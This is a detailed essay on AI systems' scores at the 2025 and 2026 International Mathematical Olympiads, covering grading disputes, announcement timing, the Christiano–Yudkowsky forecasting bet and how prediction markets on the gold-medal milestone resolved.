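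IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the coordinators found DeepMind's proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Himalaya Times, 2025). The medallists did not have the official marking schemes, which are not public. The organisers draw up a scheme for each problem before the exam, setting out how many points typical kinds of progress are worth (vEnhance, 2025, *IMO 2024 and 2025*). In late June, before the contest, Myers (2025) had argued that a proper comparison with human scores required these schemes, and that developers who wanted such a comparison should already have asked the organisers for coordinators to mark their work.

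This objection is less serious for OpenAI's score than it would be for most, because the schemes matter most when a solution is incomplete, and OpenAI claimed five complete proofs and no points for the sixth problem. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes marking a clean proof that follows an expected route as quick and very easy. Messy or unusual proofs are harder, because a coordinator has to find any gaps and decide how many points to deduct for each. OpenAI's proofs were in an odd style, but the company posted them online, where any mathematician could look for gaps.

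Both systems scored exactly the 35 points needed for gold, so losing a single point for a small gap in any of the five proofs would have left a system with silver.

The gold cutoff could also have been 36 points instead of 35. Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, which in 2025 would have been 52 or 53 of the 630. 46 students scored exactly 35 points, according to a blog post quoted by daquisu (2026), and Scientific American counted 26 who scored higher. A cutoff of 36 would therefore have produced 26 gold medals, while the cutoff of 35 produced 72, which is only slightly closer to a twelfth. With the higher cutoff, the same AI proofs would have earned silver, and a bet on gold would have had the opposite result.

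Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also doubted that the medals were very informative. Before the contest, it had noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 US olympiad, a similar exam. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The set therefore had no problems in the range of difficulty that would have shown a new ability. This is a good argument against treating the medals as evidence that AI could solve much harder problems than before. The method had still changed since 2024, when the systems had needed translated problems and days of computation.

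Formal systems also took part in 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, entered Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean. Over three days it solved four problems and part of a fifth, earning an official silver-medal score of 30 points. It completed the fifth problem after the contest with further searching. Harmonic, an American start-up, reported that its system Aristotle had solved five problems with proofs checked by Lean.

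Seed-Prover's 30 points included two for an incomplete solution, which would have earned none under the Grand Challenge's rules. Harmonic's result came closest to what Selsam had described in 2019, because Lean could check all five proofs and there was no need to argue about marks. But Harmonic had not released Aristotle as open source before the contest, so its result did not meet the written terms either.

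Whether anyone won the Grand Challenge in 2025 depends on which statement of its terms one uses. The two natural-language systems did not meet the written rules, because they produced no Lean proofs and were not public. Euronews (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not plan to release a model at that level "for many months". Under Selsam's remarks of 2021, a natural-language win would probably have counted, and the committee might also have relaxed the openness rule. But Selsam was predicting what the committee would decide, and by 2025 there was no active committee to decide.

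### The argument over the announcements

The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July 2025. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, between the closing ceremony and the party that followed, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google DeepMind announced on Monday 21 July, and Harmonic on 28 July.

The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Critics thought OpenAI's early announcement drew attention away from the students on the day they received their medals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO board had originally asked all AI labs to share results only after independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim, and that his company had respected this request. Thang Luong, who led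 the company's IMO work, told Axios that it had waited for official certification instead of publishing over the weekend, out of respect for the students (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account. He wrote that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months before the contest to take part in a version with Lean proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and nobody offered it a natural-language option. Before publishing, the company spoke to a member of the IMO's board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI waited, and Brown said nobody had asked for a later date.

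Both accounts can be true. The labs that had arranged for official marking were in regular contact with the organisers and knew what they wanted. OpenAI had no such arrangement and relied on a conversation with one board member, who may have asked less of it than the organisers had asked of everyone else. Google DeepMind also published a week before 28 July, but Hassabis said that it had received permission. The evidence supports a complaint that OpenAI did not try very hard to find out what the organisers preferred, but it does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

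These dates made no difference to a bet with a year-end deadline, but they would have mattered in a bet on which company would be first. OpenAI published its gold result first, although only graders it had chosen had marked its answers. A resolver who required marking by the IMO would have named Google DeepMind.

### 2026: perfect scores

The 2026 olympiad ended in Shanghai on 20 July. Two days later, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, had solved all six problems for a perfect score of 42. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system, Celia, on the same day. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

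The test rules were more uniform than the year before. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their answers within a set time. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded its answers. Grading by the organisers removes the main complaint about OpenAI's 2025 result, that the company had picked its own judges. AFP did not report how many hours the companies had, so a resolver applying a limit of four and a half hours per session would need to find out.

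RedNote also promised to make the model open source "in the near future". That would be too late for the Grand Challenge, which required release before the first day. It could be soon enough for AIMO's sharing rule, but AIMO would still have to approve the competition.

AFP called the two companies the first to announce their scores and expected others to follow. Myers had warned in 2023 that if companies do not have to declare in advance that they are entering, those with poor results can stay silent, and the published scores will come only from the winners. Two perfect scores show that AI can solve the whole paper, but not how often a leading system would.

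Other tests suggest that success was common. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI all scored 42 when he gave them the six problems. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested cheaper models and reported a gold-medal score from one by the Chinese company DeepSeek for 12 cents. GLM 5.2 scored 21 for $2.39, and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median human contestant, for 23 cents. Neither Das nor Cline had the IMO's coordinators mark the answers, so a score of 42 in these tests is weaker evidence than RedNote's. The tests are still useful because they do not depend on a developer's account of its own unreleased system.

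The IMO now has closer ties to OpenAI than it did. OpenAI is a top-level sponsor of the IMO Association, and in 2026 it gave every gold medallist a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro (IMO, *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*). There is no sign that this has affected any marks, but people who write bets with the IMO as the judge may want to consider it.

### How much the test conditions matter

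Terence Tao's comparison with a team leader who changes the rules for the students applies differently to each of these results. The changes he listed included extra time, rewritten questions, teamwork, and access to calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet. The leader could also suggest promising approaches and step in when a student spends too long on a hopeless one.

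Google DeepMind made several of these changes in 2024, when its system ran for days, worked on problems rewritten in formal language and used a proof assistant. In 2025 the system worked within the students' time limit and from the official wording, but Luong and Lockhart describe other help. It explored many lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer. It had a collection of good solutions to earlier mathematics problems, and its instructions included general advice on how to approach IMO questions. Students are also allowed to study past solutions and take advice before the exam, so the solutions and advice are closer to coaching than to a hint about a particular problem.

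Hints about a particular problem would be far more serious. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* asks whether the companies have published their exact prompts, since a few added words can make a problem much easier. The coordinator would have called it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 had contained the number 6 anywhere. There is no evidence that either company gave such hints, but a marker who sees only the finished proof cannot rule it out.

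Another change on Tao's list, which is hard to detect from outside, is that a company can generate many solutions, have the system grade them and submit only the best. Scientific American compares this to students who work separately and then meet to choose one answer, which would probably raise human scores too. How much it helps depends on how reliably the system identifies a correct proof. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and always selects a correct attempt when there is one, ten independent attempts raise its chance of success to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it picks an attempt at random, the chance stays at 20%.

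Tao concluded that, without a controlled test that the competing teams had not chosen themselves, people should be wary of "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" (quoted in The Sizzle) between AI models, or between models and students. He was right about comparisons between models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same score in 2025, but nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power either had used, so the tie did not show that the two systems were equally good.

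Jason Rute gave the best reply in 2021, four years before the medals. He wrote that if a team solved the IMO problems, the details would not really matter. If the team used a two-billion-dollar model or ran a solver for a month, researchers could discuss whether this was really "earning an IMO gold medal", but the work could still be good enough to publish. To address doubts about memorised solutions, he suggested asking an expert for six new problems or waiting for the next olympiad.

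The 2026 results support Rute on the broad question of whether AI could solve olympiad problems. Systems did better than in 2025 despite a stricter procedure, which suggests that the 2025 scores had not depended on generous conditions. People outside the leading labs also got similar results from models they could run themselves.

The test conditions matter much more when a bet sets a specific date and threshold. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored one point below gold after spending up to three days on problems that students get hours to solve. With one more point, they would have reached a gold-medal score in 2024 instead of 2025, and everyone with money on 2024 would have had to decide whether three days was too long.

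## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on an olympiad gold

The 2025 olympiad was the last contest that could settle the bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano had put the chance of an AI gold by then below 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Both thought AI would probably fail, so neither would have bet on it at even money. Instead, whoever had given the higher probability to the actual outcome would gain credit as a forecaster.

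### How the olympiad came into it

The bet came out of a long argument in 2021 about how abruptly AI will become powerful. Christiano expected the most capable systems to follow slightly worse ones that had already had large effects on the economy. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over his prediction that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, which would make a bet on that outcome hard to collect. When the two later discussed a bet on economic growth, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

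The olympiad takes place every July and has a result within days, so it suited a bet much better. In November 2021, Christiano first said that an AI gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". Within the week, he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on his figure, said "at least 16%" and that he would have to look into it before confidently going higher.

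Christiano (2022) published both forecasts that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They covered the contests from 2022 to 2025. To count, an AI had to be built before the contest and reach gold "under time controls etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for this. A bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit. Christiano thought that result much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

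He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Because he gave a gold an 8% chance, four contests without one should have lowered his 2040 estimate only to (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92, or about 24%.

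### Two gaps in the terms

One difference was the deadline. Yudkowsky had said he would stand by his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's summary required an AI built before the contest. If a company had finished a system in October 2025 that could win gold on that July's problems, it could have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's, even if the company had kept it secret.

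Christiano admitted in 2025 that he had used the phrase "end of 2025" early in the conversation, before he had looked at any problems. He hoped they would settle on the stricter version, which was more precise and avoided arguments about whether a system had already seen the solutions. He thought he would have said 10% for a version that let developers attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year, and much higher if any past paper had counted at any time. He would not have liked it if Yudkowsky had claimed victory based on an attempt late in 2025, but he said the claim would not have been crazy; the two of them would have been predicting different events.

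The other gap was the Grand Challenge's rule that developers must release the system as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky noticed the rule after giving his number and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the capability existed. Christiano quoted this objection in his post without answering it, and his "etc." left it unclear whether the rule applied. His later clarifications didn't mention release. The rule turned out to matter more than the deadline. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had released its system, so Christiano would have won the bet on the same scores if the rule had applied.

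### Christiano's clarifications

Manifold's market on the bet would follow what either man said, so its users had reason to press for details. Early in 2025, some of them disagreed about whether a new model could settle the bet with a gold-medal score on the 2024 exam. Christiano replied on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. Another user asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on an unclear case, such as a gold with no clear record of the computing time. According to Manifold's comment thread, Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled, and he hoped they would write it up.

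Christiano then posted a long list of conditions on the same page. The list is not among the comments in a copy of the page from 24 May 2025, but it is in one from 12 July, so he probably wrote it between those dates, before the students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. He stood to lose from a lenient reading, and he committed himself before anyone knew the result.

Under the bet's terms, the AI could write formal proofs in any system or natural-language proofs to the standard expected of contestants. It could draft many proofs for a problem but had to choose one for marking. As in the Grand Challenge, there was no partial credit. If people translated the problems into a formal language, the translation could not contain the answer or make a problem meaningfully easier for a human contestant.

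The system had four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Companies sometimes report how long each solution took but not how long the system spent on the problems it failed, so Christiano made a rule for this on Manifold. He gave the example of a system that solves problem 4 almost instantly, solves one of the day's other two problems and fails the last. He would assume that it had split the four and a half hours equally between the other two, or two and a quarter hours each. A solution that took two hours would therefore count, but one that took three hours would not. If a company gave no running time, he would ask. If he got no answer and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that the system had gone over the limit.

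"Built before the IMO" meant that the software was finished, the computers existed and someone had already chosen which version to run. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report only the one that reached gold. If each attempt had a 2% chance of gold, a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

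A company could, however, split its computers among a hundred approaches at once, provided that all of them ran within the time limit and an automatic rule picked the answer. In effect, the compute cap was everything the company owned, for four and a half hours a day. Christiano also accepted that if a hundred companies each made an attempt on their own computers, a single success would settle the bet. This follows from the wording, since the bet was about whether any AI could do it, but a yes would therefore be little evidence of how reliable the winning system was.

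He could not inspect a company's records, so he used delay as a clue. If the attempt came within a week of the olympiad and nothing suggested that the company had changed the system after a failure, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt. After a week he would become more suspicious, because a company that was ready had no reason to wait.

He was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If there was real doubt and no defensible claim to gold, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the proofs would have earned full marks on enough problems. He would imagine an effective team leader arguing the AI's case to the jury, as leaders do for students. But if a proof was so long or strange that nobody could say how a jury would treat it, he would lean toward no.

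### What the 2025 results tested

Christiano had written that he doubted several of these conditions would come up, and most did not. Both companies said their systems had worked from the official problems and taken no more than four and a half hours a day, so he did not have to divide running times or check formal translations. The ban on partial credit made no difference either, since each system earned its 35 points from five complete proofs.

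Accepting natural-language proofs was essential. If only formal proofs had counted, Harmonic's system would have been the best candidate, and Christiano would have had to check its running time and the translations of the problems.

Christiano's willingness to accept a company's own grading mattered for two days, while OpenAI's result was the only one. One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thought the model had performed at roughly gold level but that fairer judges might have put it slightly below the threshold. By Christiano's standard, a point lost for style or a small gap would not have changed the verdict. Google DeepMind's officially graded score then made OpenAI's grading irrelevant to the bet, which needed only one success.

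The hardest condition to verify was that each company had fixed its system beforehand and made one attempt. OpenAI published three days after the second paper and Google DeepMind five days after it, both within the week that Christiano allowed. That left little time to modify a system, but a company could still have run several versions in parallel and chosen among them afterwards, so the verdict on this condition depended on trusting the companies.

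After OpenAI's announcement, a reader of Christiano's original post wrote that the result probably did not count yet but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another reader thought it already met the wording about technical capability. A later commenter reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". The dispute over the deadline did not need to be settled, because a gold in July by a system built before the contest met both versions of the deadline.

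### Gold without the hardest problem

Christiano's 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem resolved no. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He made these exceptions because he thought most geometry was easy for machines and hard combinatorics, where each problem tends to need its own trick, was very difficult for them.

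In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that it was the one problem both systems failed to solve. Only six of the 630 students got full marks on it.

The second exception had affected the outcome a year earlier. Google DeepMind's 2024 system solved problem 6, an algebra question about functions, but not problem 3, a combinatorics question. Christiano's rule therefore picked problem 3 as the hardest. Anyone who used the common shorthand that problem 6 is the hardest would have said that an AI had solved the hardest problem of 2024. The system's long running time would probably have disqualified it anyway.

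Readers had criticised the rule as soon as Christiano published it, for opposite reasons. One pointed out that the organisers choose problems that are hard for students, some of which are easy for a computer. Problem 3 of the 2005 contest, an inequality, would have a one-line proof in Lean if somebody had written the right search tool. This reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold.

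Christiano partly agreed. He guessed that an inequality of this kind had a 2–3% chance of appearing in the hardest slot in any one year, or about 10% over four contests. He gave a serious effort a 50% chance of solving it, so this route alone had a probability of about 5%, more than the 4% he had given the whole claim. He kept his 4% estimate and said it would be fair to hold it against him if an AI succeeded this way, although he would regard such a success as a technicality.

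The second critic, a former silver medallist who had sat on the jury of another olympiad, thought gold was the much easier target. Existing algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems once someone had converted the text into equations. In a year with two geometry problems, that would give an AI 14 points. For gold, it would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one or two moderately difficult problems in algebra or number theory. By the critic's count, a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6.

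Christiano accepted that gold depended heavily on luck. Students can sometimes win it by solving only four problems, and an AI had four contests in which it might get a favourable paper. He was mainly confident that the hardest problems, especially those that need an improvised idea, are very hard for machines. Neither a gold medal nor his rule was a good measure of that difficulty.

The second critic was right that an AI could win gold without being able to solve the hardest problem, but both the critic and Christiano were wrong about the kind of system that would do it. Christiano had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover reaching gold in a year when the threshold was 28 or lower. That nearly happened in 2024, when Google DeepMind's formal system missed gold by one point. In 2025, general language models reached gold by writing proofs in ordinary language.

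Epoch AI had warned before the 2025 contest that medals were a "fickle metric" because people and AI systems find different problems hard, the same reason the critics gave. Christiano had written in his post that he would change his mind in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

One reader had suggested betting on all six problems instead. That bet would have resolved no in 2025, and the perfect scores of 2026 would have come one contest too late. Similarly, the Go program Zen beat John Tromp a year after the deadline of Tromp's bet.

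### What the bet was worth

Christiano measured the stakes in bits, as the difference between the two men's logarithmic scores. If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. He would have needed between seven and eight such wins to offset one loss.

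| | Gold by 2025 | No gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's Brier score, at 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky's Brier score, at 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Gain in bits | 1 to Yudkowsky | 0.13 to Christiano |

Lopsided stakes like these are fair when one outcome is much less likely than the other. By their own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano about 0.04. Someone who put the chance of gold at 11.6% would have expected both to break even.

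The calculation needs exact probabilities, but the original terms gave only "less than 8%" and "more than 16%". Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI succeeded. He argued that Yudkowsky should then state a higher number in advance, so that he would also lose more credit if no AI did. At 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would have stood to gain 1.9 bits from a gold and lose 0.39 bits without one. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano announced that he would treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

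The same arithmetic can be applied to disputes that never arose. If Christiano had conceded on the looser deadline, to which he would have assigned 10%, Yudkowsky would have gained log₂(0.16 / 0.10), or 0.68 bits. If the grading had been doubtful and Christiano had settled at, say, 70%, a weighted average of the two outcomes would have given Yudkowsky 0.66 bits. Ambiguous terms could thus have reduced his gain by about a third without reversing the result.

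Christiano first wrote that people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight (one bit of evidence) if an AI won gold, or Christiano 1.1 times the weight if none did. A commenter illustrated this with money. If each man starts with 1,000 units and they bet at nine to one, with Christiano risking 333 and Yudkowsky 37, a gold leaves Yudkowsky with almost exactly twice as much as Christiano.

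Another commenter thought this far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said that people already knew a good deal about both men's judgement, and that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each rather than their whole views of AI. A large part of the original argument had been about whether AI progress is smooth in areas where many people are working. Christiano had also said in the post that the result would have little bearing on that question, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

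Another reason for caution is that Yudkowsky won with a Brier score of 0.706, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Some readers in 2022 were closer. One posted an estimate of 30%, and another believed that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%.

In his 2025 clarifications, written before he knew he had lost, Christiano said that his initial pessimism was a classic case of overestimating how hard a task in one's own field is for a machine. He suspected that this bias, and a wish to be consistent with what he had first said, had kept his final estimate too low. But he thought the larger reason was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He also pointed to a selection effect. Yudkowsky had picked this claim out of many because he disagreed with it most, so it was more likely than most to be one of Christiano's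 mistakes.

### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

A simpler bet on the same milestone avoided some of these problems. In May 2023, the LessWrong user azsantosk (2023) announced in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* a wager with Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. azsantosk had once reached the last stage of selection for Brazil's olympiad team.

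Azsantosk and Vassar bet at even odds, so azsantosk thought the chance of an AI gold was above 50% and Vassar presumably thought it was below. The terms don't show how far above or below. Christiano and Yudkowsky's method would have distinguished a forecast of 55% from one of 95%.

The conditions followed a Metaculus question, except that azsantosk would win even if the AI was closed-source. If the two bettors could not agree on the outcome, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would adjudicate. Christiano had left doubtful cases to his own judgement, and Yudkowsky could have judged them differently.

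One reader objected that the winning AI would probably have trained on olympiad questions like those in the test, and gave only a 30–35% chance that an AI would win without ever training on contest problems. azsantosk replied that the Metaculus terms already required the most recent olympiad paper, which kept the test questions out of the training data. To azsantosk, practice on older papers seemed fair because students do the same.

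azsantosk also said what a loss would mean: that superintelligence was further away, and that AI was probably held back by its methods of searching for solutions rather than by the size of its models. After Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in 2024, azsantosk thought a win very likely.

The July 2025 scores met the conditions azsantosk had described, and they came in time whether "by 2026" meant the start or the end of that year. On those terms azsantosk won the $500, though the post and its comments record neither a payment nor a ruling by Mowshowitz.

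## Prediction markets on the same gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky's terms applied only to their own bet, but thousands of other people were trading on the same milestone. Before the July 2025 olympiad, Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus all had questions that could be loosely summarised as "Will an AI win gold?" After the two 35-point scores, some of these questions resolved yes, at least one resolved no, and others stayed open.

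### The bettors' word

The largest market, the one that followed the two bettors, was on Manifold, a site that uses play money called mana. By 12 July 2025, three days before the exam, about 2,900 people had traded 5 million mana in it, and the price of yes was 45%. In the winter the price had jumped to 85%, which one trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift". Some traders attributed the jump to o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. In the spring, others pointed to a test in which leading language models had scored below 5% on the US olympiad.

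Austin, the Manifold founder who had opened the market, confirmed that a statement from either bettor would be enough for yes, even if the other disagreed, though he would first give them time to reach agreement. One trader objected that this favoured yes. Indeed, if each man had an independent 50% chance of accepting a doubtful result, at least one of them would accept it 75% of the time. Yudkowsky, who stood to gain from a gold, could also have resolved the market to yes on his own. Christiano, who was on the losing side, reportedly conceded, which left little room for dispute.

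In December 2024, Manifold cancelled a parallel version of this market that offered cash prizes. Its staff said that the resolution criteria were not good enough for a cash market and that they had converted the market in haste. The play-money version continued with the same criteria.

### The students' time limit

A user named jack wrote the Manifold market with the long list of rules, including the students' time limit and the one-month deadline for reports. Manifold listed the market at 38%, with 318 traders, on 9 July 2025.

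Soon after Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in 2024, traders on Manifold objected that jack's terms did not require developers to finish the system before the contest. They argued that a company could adjust its software slightly after seeing the problems, or try many versions until one succeeded, and no newspaper could check. jack replied that most leading models are closed, so the condition could be enforced only if the system had to be open source. That requirement would have excluded a result like DeepMind's even if it had met the time limit and reached gold, and jack wanted such a result to count. jack thought the terms balanced the risk of rewarding a cheat against the risk of rejecting a real success about as well as possible.

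jack also fixed smaller points a year ahead. A trader noticed that the exam falls in the middle of the olympiad's official dates, so a deadline one month after the last official date allowed a few extra days. jack kept the deadline as written, because the exact number of days did not matter much. The July scores met the terms with a month to spare.

One trader on Manifold thought jack's market was much closer to the spirit of the question than the bettors' market. Solutions appear online almost as soon as the exam ends, so a model tested in December would probably have seen them. Others pointed to the text, which specified an AI "made before the IMO". The first trader replied that developers work on a model in many stages and could easily claim to have finished it earlier than they had.

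jack's market traded a little lower, as it should have given the terms. Almost any result that satisfied jack would also have satisfied one of the bettors, but an attempt in the autumn might have satisfied only Yudkowsky.

### Systems that outsiders could already use

Two smaller Manifold markets, one on public access and one on prior publication, excluded the winning systems. According to Manifold, the prior-publication market stood at 12% beforehand, though it had only nine traders.

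Just after selling 302 mana of yes, a trader in Manifold's public-access market wrote that a laboratory might train a gold-level system before July and then need several months to prepare it for release. OpenAI's announcement in July later described almost exactly this situation.

After the contest, a group of researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model already available to the public, had solved five of the six problems. They had run it inside a harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and permitted actions. On its face, the result could have reversed both markets.

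The creator of the public-access market had based the "no" verdict on an evaluation by MathArena. When a trader raised the Gemini result, the creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one solution 20 times. With the solutions public, prompt writers could unintentionally pass information to the model. To test this, the creator offered every "yes" bettor twice what a "yes" verdict would have paid if someone found a prompt that took an existing model to gold on the 2025 paper and the identical prompt took it to gold or close to it on the 2026 paper. The 2026 problems did not exist yet, so nobody could have fitted the prompt to them.

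In the other market, a trader on Manifold found that the Gemini paper mentioned small hints for the first two problems in a footnote and didn't mention a time limit. Even without the hints, the harness would have been in question, because the researchers published it after the contest, although Google had published the model before. The trader thought that this much new software should rule the result out, but admitted to having a stake in the answer. The price was down to 5% in a later copy on Manifold, so most traders apparently agreed.

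### Polymarket's two sources

In Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million in real money, according to Struct, a website that lists Polymarket transactions. Under the broad opening terms, the market would resolve to yes if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math ..." by the end of the year. The terms then named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution source, and the market would resolve to yes if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

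Neither source could show this. The Grand Challenge's committee had been inactive for years, and AIMO had not awarded its grand prize. Around the deadline, "yes" traded at 0.1 cents. Several people spent a few cents on it as a long-shot bet, while one trader repeatedly paid $99.90 for "no" contracts that could return $100. These prices suggest a verdict of "no". They also make a serious formal challenge unlikely, since one would have made "yes" worth more.

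Holders of yes could argue that the opening sentence stood on its own, because the terms made a win in either contest sufficient for yes but not explicitly necessary. But the olympiad had not awarded a medal to any AI, and if the opening sentence were enough by itself, there would have been little reason to name a resolution source.

A formal challenge on this point would probably have ended in a vote by UMA token holders. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg report that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in such votes. A small group could therefore have decided whether the opening sentence should be read on its own.

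In the months before the contest, a trader in jack's market noticed that yes was trading at about 30% on real-money markets and about 70% on Manifold. Another Manifold trader suggested that the real-money markets were "probably about an open source AI getting gold". This was right in substance. Polymarket's terms did not contain the words "open source", but traders who followed the links to the rules of the two contests would find that both required the winner to share its system.

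The price gap looked like a guaranteed profit to anyone who assumed that the markets covered the same event. Suppose a trader bought yes on Polymarket at 30 cents and no on Manifold at 30, treating one unit of mana as a cent. The pair cost 60, and if both markets had to resolve the same way, exactly one contract would pay 100. In July an AI reached gold without meeting Polymarket's conditions, so both contracts became worthless. Someone who took the opposite positions, at 70 each, paid 140 and collected 200.

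If only a gold-level system could satisfy Polymarket's terms, the two prices implied that such a system had a 43% chance (0.30 / 0.70) of meeting the other conditions within the year. That now looks too high, since those conditions required the developer to share the system and one of two outside bodies to recognise the win. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) was directly about AIMO's grand prize, and on 4 July 2025 Metaculus users gave a 17% chance to 2025 and 32% to 2026.

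### The 2026 successor

Polymarket opened a market for 2026 on 12 November 2025, four months after the gold-level scores, and kept the wording and the two sources. In June 2026, yes traded at 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. RedNote and Huawei reported perfect scores in July, but after the contest Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed yes at 15% to 22%, at least 60 points below the June price.

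People who paid 82 cents in June were probably betting on the headline. They could have checked how the 2025 market, which had the same wording, traded at its deadline. But the June price is weak evidence of what informed people thought, because only 99 people had traded by then, for a total of about $6,000, and one trader had taken the no side in most of the latest trades, usually for a few dollars or less. Even after the olympiad, total trading had reached only $10,014.

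A summary on the Polymarket page said the price was low mainly because the olympiad admits only school students under 20 and no AI had formally competed. Those are reasons to doubt that the opening sentence applied, but the summary leaves out the named sources. If AIMO awarded its grand prize before 31 December 2026, the market would resolve to yes even though no AI had entered the olympiad.

### The Metaculus dates

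Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asked for a date instead of a yes or no. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a social media post that lists the median forecast as 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The post ends the list with "Final result, July 2025" and omits "open-source" from the question's title.

The question had not resolved. It still required an open-source system, a condition azsantosk and Vassar had left out of their bet. The 2021 median forecast was about 18 years later than July 2025, but the forecasters had been asked about an open-source system, so their error depends on when one succeeded.

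On 4 July 2025, the median forecast was 21 June 2026. After the two companies announced gold-level scores, one copy of the Metaculus page showed 15 August 2026 and another showed 28 August. Forecasters had therefore moved the date about two months later while newspapers were reporting that AI had reached the milestone.

The median forecast shifted more on a related question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). It was 1 December 2025 in the spring, 10 January 2026 just before the contest and 7 July 2026 some time after it. The olympiad's annual schedule probably explains much of this. A median in January meant that forecasters thought success at the 2025 contest roughly as likely as a later date. Once public models had fallen well short in July, the next new set of problems was a year away. A model released in the autumn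 could still try the 2025 problems, but people would ask whether it had trained on the solutions.

The table sets these questions side by side, along with the small Manifold market on several olympiads, whose terms were one line long.

| Question | Main conditions | Shortly before the contest | After the July 2025 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
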